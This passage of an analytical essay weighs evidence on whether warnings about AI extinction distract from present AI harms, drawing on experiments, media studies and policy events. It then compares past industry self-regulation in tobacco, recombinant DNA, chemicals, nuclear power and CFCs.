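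People who read the extinction headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but no less capable of causing immediate harm. In Study 1 they thought it more capable of immediate harm as well, perhaps because a frightening story about AI makes people more suspicious of it in general.

Only one result supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Study 3 was the better test because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than one picked at random. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect somewhere between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. This is consistent with a small distraction effect among Americans, but not a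 large one. The results might differ because half the participants in Study 2 were British, while Study 3 had no British participants.

People in Study 3 also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They expected both kinds of harm to matter about equally if they happened. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

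Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, responded to the paper by saying that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished two versions of the argument, one about individual opinions and one about the coalitions that influence policy, and thought that events had supported neither.

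### What could the experiments have missed?

The Zurich results are about ratings, and a person can rate every danger nine out of ten, so the results don't show what people would give up if they had to choose. A legislature does have to choose, because it can't spend the same morning on both extinction and deepfakes.

The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people read five headlines. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, must already have heard a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had made them care less about present harms, five more headlines might not have revealed the effect.

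Longer texts can change opinions too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little or no effect. But it also analysed responses from 97 people who had read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, and their views of AI changed substantially in a single session. Because the articles combined the two kinds of danger, the experiment can't show whether attention to one displaced attention to the other.

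The critics object specifically to warnings from people who sell AI, but neither experiment varied the speaker. A separate 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans did, giving participants information about AI's environmental impact from either a scientist or a journalist, but it didn't include anyone who sells AI or any warning about extinction. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers respond differently to the same extinction warning when it comes from an AI executive rather than an independent scientist.

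Readers in such an experiment might dismiss the executive's warning as advertising, or they might believe it more readily because it seems to go against the executive's interests. Researchers could also test whether the warning made people more willing to let the company regulate itself, which is the effect Kayser-Bril thinks such warnings have.

### How much news coverage does extinction get?

Space in the news is limited, so one subject can push out another even if readers can worry about both. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024.

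| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse images and toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk was far from dominating the news, even in a period that included both 2023 letters, but it received almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage, which is already happening, and nearly as much as harmful content. An article could fall into several categories.

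These figures combine almost three years, so they can't show whether coverage of present harms fell after the spring of 2023. They are also approximate. In a sample the researchers checked, the model had put about 15% of the harms in clearly wrong categories. Paywalls kept many articles out of the count.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used different categories to sort 12,385 articles from six countries, and found a gap more relevant to this dispute. The category covering over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human agency appeared in 9.3% of articles, the least of any category. It is also the closest to the harm to chatbot users that companies and universities rarely study.

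Extinction probably wasn't what crowded those harms out, because it was part of a broader category, AI's failures and limitations, which was not among the leading ones either. Job losses, inequality and malicious use took up much more space. The sample also ends ten months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so it misses most of the coverage of suicides linked to chatbots.

### Searches and grants after the 2023 letters

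In spring 2023, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation from Google and the extinction statement made headlines. Google searches for copyright, AI ethics and algorithmic bias were higher afterwards than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons were lower.

However, growing interest in AI as a whole could have hidden a shift of attention away from present harms. A regression on search data from January 2022 onwards is an attempt to separate the two effects. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and those about AI ethics by 0.1. Searches about algorithmic bias rose by 0.2, though this could be chance. The regression assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which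 is unlikely. The results give the critics a little support on copyright and almost none on bias.

Organisations that work on present harms kept their main donors. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where the critic Dylan Baker worked, from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

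Foundations often plan grants months in advance, so money awarded in August 2023 may reflect decisions from before the letters. A few grants also can't show how much these groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. But the two causes rely on partly different donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been funding research on catastrophic AI risks for years, and it might not otherwise have spent that money on algorithmic bias.

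### Did extinction take over government agendas?

By late 2023, existential risk had come up at the White House, at 10 Downing Street and in the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. *Nature*'s editors had by then urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

The organisers of the UK's AI Safety Summit that November largely ignored their advice. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and job losses. That was a reasonable division of labour for a two-day international meeting, provided the other bodies dealt with those problems.

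Governments mostly moved on from extinction within 15 months of putting it at the top of their agenda, but many became more interested in economic growth than in protecting people from bias or fraud. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments gave innovation and inclusion the same priority as safety. In February 2025 the French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to discuss opportunity instead of safety. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later, with "people, planet and progress" as its themes.

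The British government gave the critics better evidence in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can create this kind of "visibility gap" around documented harms. But the institute still addressed some present harms, since it also gained a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child abuse images.

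American policy has shown little sign that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed both kinds of protection. Four months later he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress has passed no comparable law about extinction risk from AI.

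The UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes technology executives more prominent, which then draws attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation could have this effect. But they might be just as prominent if nobody talked about extinction, because they run some of the world's most important companies.

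### Did officials overlook extinction before 2023?

Kayser-Bril claims that official documents from 2016 and 2021 never listed societal collapse as a risk of AI. The best-known American document from 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published that October, describes a scenario in which superintelligent machines escape human control, leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

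If that is the document Kayser-Bril means, he is wrong that it omits the danger but largely right that the danger had little influence on policy. The council called the scenario a "dystopian vision" and a long-standing subject of science fiction, and concluded that such fears "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It also thought the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified, because the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible. On that view, present and future risks don't compete much.

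The report notes that "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to the danger, so executives were already involved in the debate seven years before the open letters. But industry was divided. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes some of the 161 responses to a government request for comments. A researcher at OpenAI recommended public funding for work on aligning AI with its users' values, while the US Chamber of Commerce, which now has more AI lobbyists than any other organisation, dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI".

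Kayser-Bril's description fits the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act much better. The Commission sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. The proposal had no category for a general-purpose model that might escape human control. So official interest in extinction did grow sharply in 2023, although it didn't start then.

### Did the warnings weaken the EU's AI Act?

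Kayser-Bril also suggests that the new interest in extinction helped to weaken the AI Act, but the dates don't fit well. Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. In the same speech, she urged lawmakers to adopt the Act as soon as possible and said she wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it came into force. Her Commission didn't propose loosening the Act until November 2025, which was 26 months later, not "a few months". It wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months because the technical standards weren't ready and it hoped to reduce the burden on European businesses, neither of which has to do with extinction.

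In the autumn of 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the Act by replacing binding rules for the models that underlie products like ChatGPT with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The rules the three governments opposed were the ones most relevant to catastrophic risk, so anyone who feared extinction had a reason to defend them. OpenAI had begun lobbying for lighter treatment in 2022, before either open letter.

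The EU strengthened protections against present harms in several ways while extinction was in the news. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned four practices, including social scoring by public authorities, and the final Act bans eight. The added bans include scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases and using AI to infer the emotions of employees and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Parliament voted for a tougher version of the Act on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, and negotiators agreed on the main terms that December.

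The final Act also regulates AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and requires labels on deepfakes. Its duties for models with "systemic risk" were added to these rules without replacing them.

Negotiators did make some concessions. Police may use live facial recognition in certain cases, although Parliament had voted for a complete ban. A company may also decide that its system in a high-risk field is not high-risk, if the system meets certain conditions. Police forces and businesses had ordinary reasons to want these exceptions, whatever they thought about extinction.

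The critics have a stronger case about what happened later. The duties for models with systemic risk began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's proposal to loosen the Act left them largely alone but would postpone the rules on hiring, education and credit. People facing a biased hiring system would then wait longer for protection. The critics had feared this order of priorities, though the delay doesn't show that talk of extinction caused it.

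### Does the public find extinction compelling?

If extinction is an effective diversion, people should find it at least as compelling as the harms it is supposed to hide. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Unlike participants in the Zurich experiments, they therefore could not rate every message highly.

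Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. Even people aged 18 to 24 placed extinction only fourth out of six.

A ranking shows which messages did better than others, but not how many people each one would persuade. Each theme had three messages, so the wording of one could greatly affect the theme's result. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the result for the mental health theme. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations that want more action on AI, including on extinction. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, although the result supports their advice to campaign on jobs and children instead. Opinions may have changed since the executives'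 warnings of September 2026.

Search data from the same paper support this. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. One teenager's death, which his parents blamed on a product already in use, seems to have raised more public interest in regulation than any warning about extinction.

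Voters have so little interest in extinction risk that executives would have trouble distracting them with it. A critic could reply that companies want a subject voters find dull. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves argue that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, elites and institutions decide the outcome, which favours an industry with many lobbyists. A debate about extinction might therefore leave companies freer to get their way than a debate about children would.

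But for this to work, talk of extinction would have to keep the more emotive subjects out of public debate, and it has not done so since August 2025. California passed its law on companion chatbots within two months of the Raine lawsuit, and nine states have since sued OpenAI. Officials may be easier to distract than voters, because they hear the executives' warnings in person and decide what goes on the agenda. Neither the message test nor the Zurich experiments included officials.

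## What happened in earlier industries that warned about or policed themselves?

AI companies began warning about their products too recently for anyone to know whether such warnings lead to protection or replace it. Five older cases have decades of history: tobacco, genetics, chemicals, nuclear power and refrigerants. In each, the people who made or used a dangerous technology responded publicly to the danger and proposed a way of dealing with it. The results ranged from half a century of deception to one of the most successful environmental treaties.

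### Tobacco companies promise to investigate

In December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's survival. They turned to Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December.

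The firm's founder, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. According to the historian Allan Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill and his staff thought it shortsighted to attack researchers personally or just assure people that cigarettes were safe. They also thought advertising would not restore confidence, because it was obviously self-serving. Science had a reputation for being disinterested, so Hill wanted the companies to take control of the science. His staff looked for scientists who doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of its cause.

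The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) appeared on 4 January as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The companies admitted that respectable doctors had carried out the experiments linking smoking to cancer, but said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with a board of disinterested scientists to advise on it.

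In their public statements, tobacco companies left out what their own scientists thought. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Three years later his colleague Alan Rodgman wrote that the company needed a way to remove potentially cancer-causing compounds from cigarette smoke.

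Nobody outside the tobacco industry could enforce its promise to fund research. The companies chose the scientific board, and the board's first chairman testified in 1960 that the committee had not funded any studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the committee had supported said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

Much of that work was good science. In *Cigarette Disinformation*, the historian Robert Proctor (2014) calls it "distraction research" and credits it with ten Nobel prizes. An honest study of another cause of cancer could help the companies as much as a dishonest study of cigarettes, because it kept open the question of whether smoking caused cancer.

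The companies used voluntary rules in a similar way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company. The document shows that the companies knew their voluntary agreements on packaging and marketing didn't work. They promoted the agreements anyway, to prevent binding rules and improve their access to governments.

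Philip Morris did not acknowledge the scientific consensus on its website until October 1999. A 1998 settlement with American states had already dissolved the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies. A 2006 court ruling banned American tobacco companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. By 2008, lung cancer was killing about 1.5 million people a year. In *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, Proctor considers around 95% of those deaths preventable.

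### Biologists pause their own experiments

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes their fear that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross into new species and escape from the laboratory, though nothing of the kind had happened. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could safely resume.

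Asilomar is the closest parallel to today's AI warnings because the people warning about the research were also doing it, and some stood to profit from it. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the basic method of cloning genes, both signed the letter. Stanford University applied for a patent on that method less than four months after the letter appeared, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

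The participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. A university that broke them could lose its funding, but a private company without federal money did not have to follow them. As OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* points out, standards for the industry's products came later.

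Those who call the conference a success can point out that researchers observed the pause, resumed work with precautions, and relaxed the rules as evidence grew that most experiments were safer than they had feared. Nobody is known to have fallen ill because a recombinant organism escaped. Paul Berg, who led the group that wrote the letter, argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had also earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves.

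Several historians think the Asilomar organisers succeeded by leaving out the harder questions. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky describes how they concentrated on the technical problem of containing organisms and set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) argues that defining the problem this way kept decisions with scientists, and that commercial competition later helped weaken the controls. J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2015) objects to the story people have since told about Asilomar, which he thinks has taught them that scientists should decide which future dangers deserve attention, while democratic institutions wait for scientists to tell them.

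People who attended the conference supplied some of the evidence for this criticism. One of the four non-scientists there later brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar. They agreed that the 1975 meeting had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately limited it to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). The lawyers at the 1975 meeting also gave the scientists a selfish reason to be careful. One of them, Capron, recalled the warning that if the scientists weren't careful, "there would be others who would step in", and that these people would know less and care less about the scientists' enthusiasm for their field (Michigan Public, 2025).

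Both sides therefore agree that the agenda was narrow but disagree about whether that was a fault. It was a sensible way to get a quick agreement on laboratory accidents, but it left out real problems. The Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and no laboratory safety rule could have prevented it. Members of Congress proposed laws in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered companies too, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

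People worried about AI have studied this history for years. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Katja Grace's *The Asilomar Conference*. Grace wanted to find out whether scientists had foreseen a danger and reduced it, and what AI researchers could learn from them. Two years later the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar.

### Chemical companies adopt a code without penalties

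The American chemical industry began to police itself because people had stopped trusting it. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations generally impose environmental codes on their members only when citizens and governments think the industry lacks self-control or is inherently unsafe.

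In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. By adopting it, the industry admitted that its plants could harm their neighbours and that it had to reduce pollution. But the codes did not specify by how much, so each company set its own targets. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reductions by using less paper in its offices.

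Companies also assessed their own progress every year and did not need outside verification. The association could expel a persistent offender but had not done so. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law often prevents companies from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement.

The best-known test of the programme is *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the business scholars King and Lenox. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of dangerous chemicals. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996.

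A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of the accidental spill that a company must report to the government. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit:

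expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

King and Lenox scored each factory by the difference between its actual and expected emissions, which showed whether it was dirtier or cleaner than similar factories. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger factories more weight, and measured how the averages changed from year to year.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than others in the same line of business. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about the rest. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve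 faster. The evidence is too weak to conclude that it made them worse.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and that the study covers only pollution, not accidents or product safety.

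They say the codes may be a "smoke screen". Without a common code, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn about the companies from the differences. If every company adopts the same code and nobody checks compliance, outsiders can't tell the careless companies from the careful ones. The chemical companies also wanted mainly to protect a shared reputation. A trade association can improve that reputation by changing what people think about pollution, without reducing the pollution itself.

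Outside researchers using public data helped to reform Responsible Care, which its members had not fixed themselves. By 2002 the association had replaced the codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification, its representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox said in the same article that public pressure and more efficient production had done most to clean up the industry. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his co-author King later cited a federal report that gave their study a direct role in the programme's reform.

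### Nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open. A valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread such lessons.

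The main account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), for which he carried out well over 100 interviews. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and calls INPO's success surprising. His main explanation, reflected in the title, is that the companies believed another serious accident anywhere might end nuclear power nationwide, so every operator had a reason to care how the worst one behaved.

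INPO sent teams of experienced operators to each plant, where they could spot problems that a paper review would miss. The teams graded the plants, and chief executives learned at private meetings how their grades compared with their peers'. A bad grade was embarrassing and could raise a company's insurance premiums. Emergency reactor shutdowns, a common sign of poor operation, fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s.

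Embarrassment was not always enough. King and Lenox, comparing INPO with Responsible Care, emphasise the role of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the right to run its reactor. There were also few operators, and because most electricity companies were regulated monopolies, they lost little by sharing safety information or spending more than other companies.

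Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, gives more credit to insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators help to pay for a serious accident at anyone else's plant, and a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insured. He considers INPO's inspectors much more competent than the government's. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* is also scathing about the commission, accusing it of giving way to the industry for nearly twenty years and letting serious safety problems fester.

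These criticisms make it harder to say which part of the system worked, but they don't refute Rees, because a regulator that rarely uses its power can still get companies to take other people's warnings seriously. INPO also kept its inspection reports confidential, so the public had to trust that the grades were honest. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, which INPO and the commission had both missed.

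### DuPont finds a profit in a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity and more than half of America's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it helped fund that research and warned that an industry worth $8 billion a year, with 200,000 jobs, was at risk.

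The promise required very little of DuPont as long as the company could dispute the evidence. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's chairman as calling the theory "a load of rubbish" in 1975. In 1980 DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against further regulation. When the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, the company stopped funding its research into substitutes.

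In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain why DuPont changed its mind. Consumers had turned against aerosol sprays in the 1970s, and the United States had banned most uses of CFCs in them. That left American CFC factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont knew of possible substitutes, but they would cost five to ten times as much, and no customer would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal.

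In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The cause was still uncertain, but the hole frightened people in a way gradual decline had not. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer, and its managers expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits on CFCs. It preferred these to American limits alone, which would have left its European competitors free to sell CFCs.

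A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already made the commercial decision in 1986, when it realised that its future lay in substitutes. By 1991 the company was urging the American government to move faster.

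Maxwell and Briscoe also credit Irving Shapiro, DuPont's chairman from 1974, with teaching the company to work with governments instead of fighting every law. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, is more sceptical that individuals mattered, because the company's management was consistent while its strategy appeared to change. That suggests the apparent change came more from the new evidence and the new market, which neither account disputes.

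DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and limited some substitutes that also damaged ozone. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's product. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they could not make the new chemicals. The treaty still worked, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

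### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) had already set out a theory that fits DuPont well. Its example was American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle wrote the article while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, after finding that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

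The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, while the bootleggers quietly provide money and influence. In Yandle's view, neither moral arguments nor campaign contributions are enough on their own to get the law passed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* presents this as an addition to George Stigler's theory, which predicts which interest groups will win the rules they want, and to Sam Peltzman's reply that no group can win everything.

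Yandle advises looking at the details of a rule, because the two groups' interests differ there. Bootleggers want a ban on legal Sunday sales but don't want people to stop drinking on Sundays. In 1977, for example, Congress made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive equipment for removing sulphur, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the West. Yandle regards strict standards for newcomers and exemptions for existing plants as signs that bootleggers influenced a rule.

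Critics of AI companies soon borrowed Yandle's theory. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen cast people who fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who want protection from start-ups and open-source competitors as the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in such start-ups, so he had an interest in the argument too. An AI executive can also fill both roles, making the moral case and collecting the profit, which further complicates the argument. Yandle described something similar in climate politics, writing that "the bootleggers show up in Baptist costumes".

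The theory's weakness is that almost every rule helps somebody. Yandle himself says that once people understand it, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere. Finding a company that gains from a safety rule doesn't prove that the company caused it, or that the rule is bad. For example, the Baptists' warnings about the ozone layer were correct, even though DuPont stood to gain from the rules they supported.

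### Did big companies want the first federal regulations?

Historians have argued about a similar question since 1963, when Gabriel Kolko published *The Triumph of Conservatism*. Kolko studied the Progressive Era, roughly the first two decades of the twentieth century, when the American government began to regulate railways, food, banks and large corporations. He argued that big business had wanted many of the new laws, whereas the usual account was that reformers had forced them on big business.

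In Kolko's account, the great mergers around 1900 failed to create secure monopolies. New competitors kept appearing and the merged companies lost market share, so they turned to Washington for stability. National rules would also protect them from more hostile state legislatures. Large meatpackers, for example, benefited from federal inspection because European countries had restricted American meat, and an official stamp reassured foreign buyers. Kolko made a similar case about the railways in 1965. The Pennsylvania Railroad helped draft the 1903 law against secret discounts, which powerful customers had been extracting from railways.

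His critics reply that he made business look too united and too successful. Robert Wiebe had shown in 1962 that businessmen disagreed according to their region, industry and size, with shippers often fighting railways. The meatpackers resisted the stricter version of the 1906 inspection law, although they got taxpayers to pay for the inspectors. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) argued that federal regulators later refused the railways the higher rates they needed and deprived them of investment, which counts against the claim that the railways controlled their regulator.

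In 1975 the business historian Thomas McCraw reviewed the debate and concluded that neither capture nor the public interest could explain American regulation as a whole. Kolko's evidence shows that companies sometimes ask for regulation because it suits them, but it is much weaker evidence that they will control the regulation that follows. The AI companies that want Congress to override state laws have the motive Kolko described, but the railways' experience suggests that a national regulator may later make decisions they dislike.

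### When did self-interest produce protection?

Motives are a poor predictor of what happened in the five cases. The chemical companies wanted to rescue their reputation, the nuclear operators wanted to save their industry, and DuPont wanted a more profitable product. All three motives were selfish, but only some of the promises to improve made a clear difference.

An outsider's power to penalise companies seems to have mattered most. The nuclear commission could close a plant, the National Institutes of Health could withdraw a grant, and governments could ban a chemical. Responsible Care and the tobacco committee had no comparable outsider backing them. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and usually also on impartial checks. King and Lenox add that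 the outsiders must know enough to tell good companies from bad ones.

Companies also behaved better when they stood to lose from each other's failures or gain from a stricter rule. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why a shared reputation gives companies only a weak incentive to behave well. When one company fails to regulate itself, the harm is spread across the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Nuclear operators faced the same temptation, but inspections, insurance and the threat of closure gave each operator a strong reason to resist it.

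| Case | What could outsiders see? | Who could penalise a company? | What did companies gain from real protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Disease statistics, but not the companies' own findings | Nobody, until lawsuits decades later | Nothing; fewer people would smoke |
| Asilomar | Published experiments | The main public funder | Freedom to resume research |
| Responsible Care | Emissions of listed chemicals | The trade association, which expelled nobody | A share in a better reputation |
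| INPO | Plant closures and accidents, but not INPO's reports | The federal regulator and, in effect, insurers | Survival of the industry |
| DuPont | Ozone levels and CFC production | Governments | A market for expensive substitutes |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Models' behaviour in tests, but few records of use | Courts, some states and the European Union | A share in public trust, at the risk of losing a lead |

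Five famous cases can't prove a general law, and historians could choose others. The effect of enforcement is also hard to separate from how hard each problem was to fix. Laboratories could contain bacteria without giving up biology, and DuPont could replace CFCs without giving up chemicals, but a cigarette company could not make smoking safe.

### Where does AI fit?

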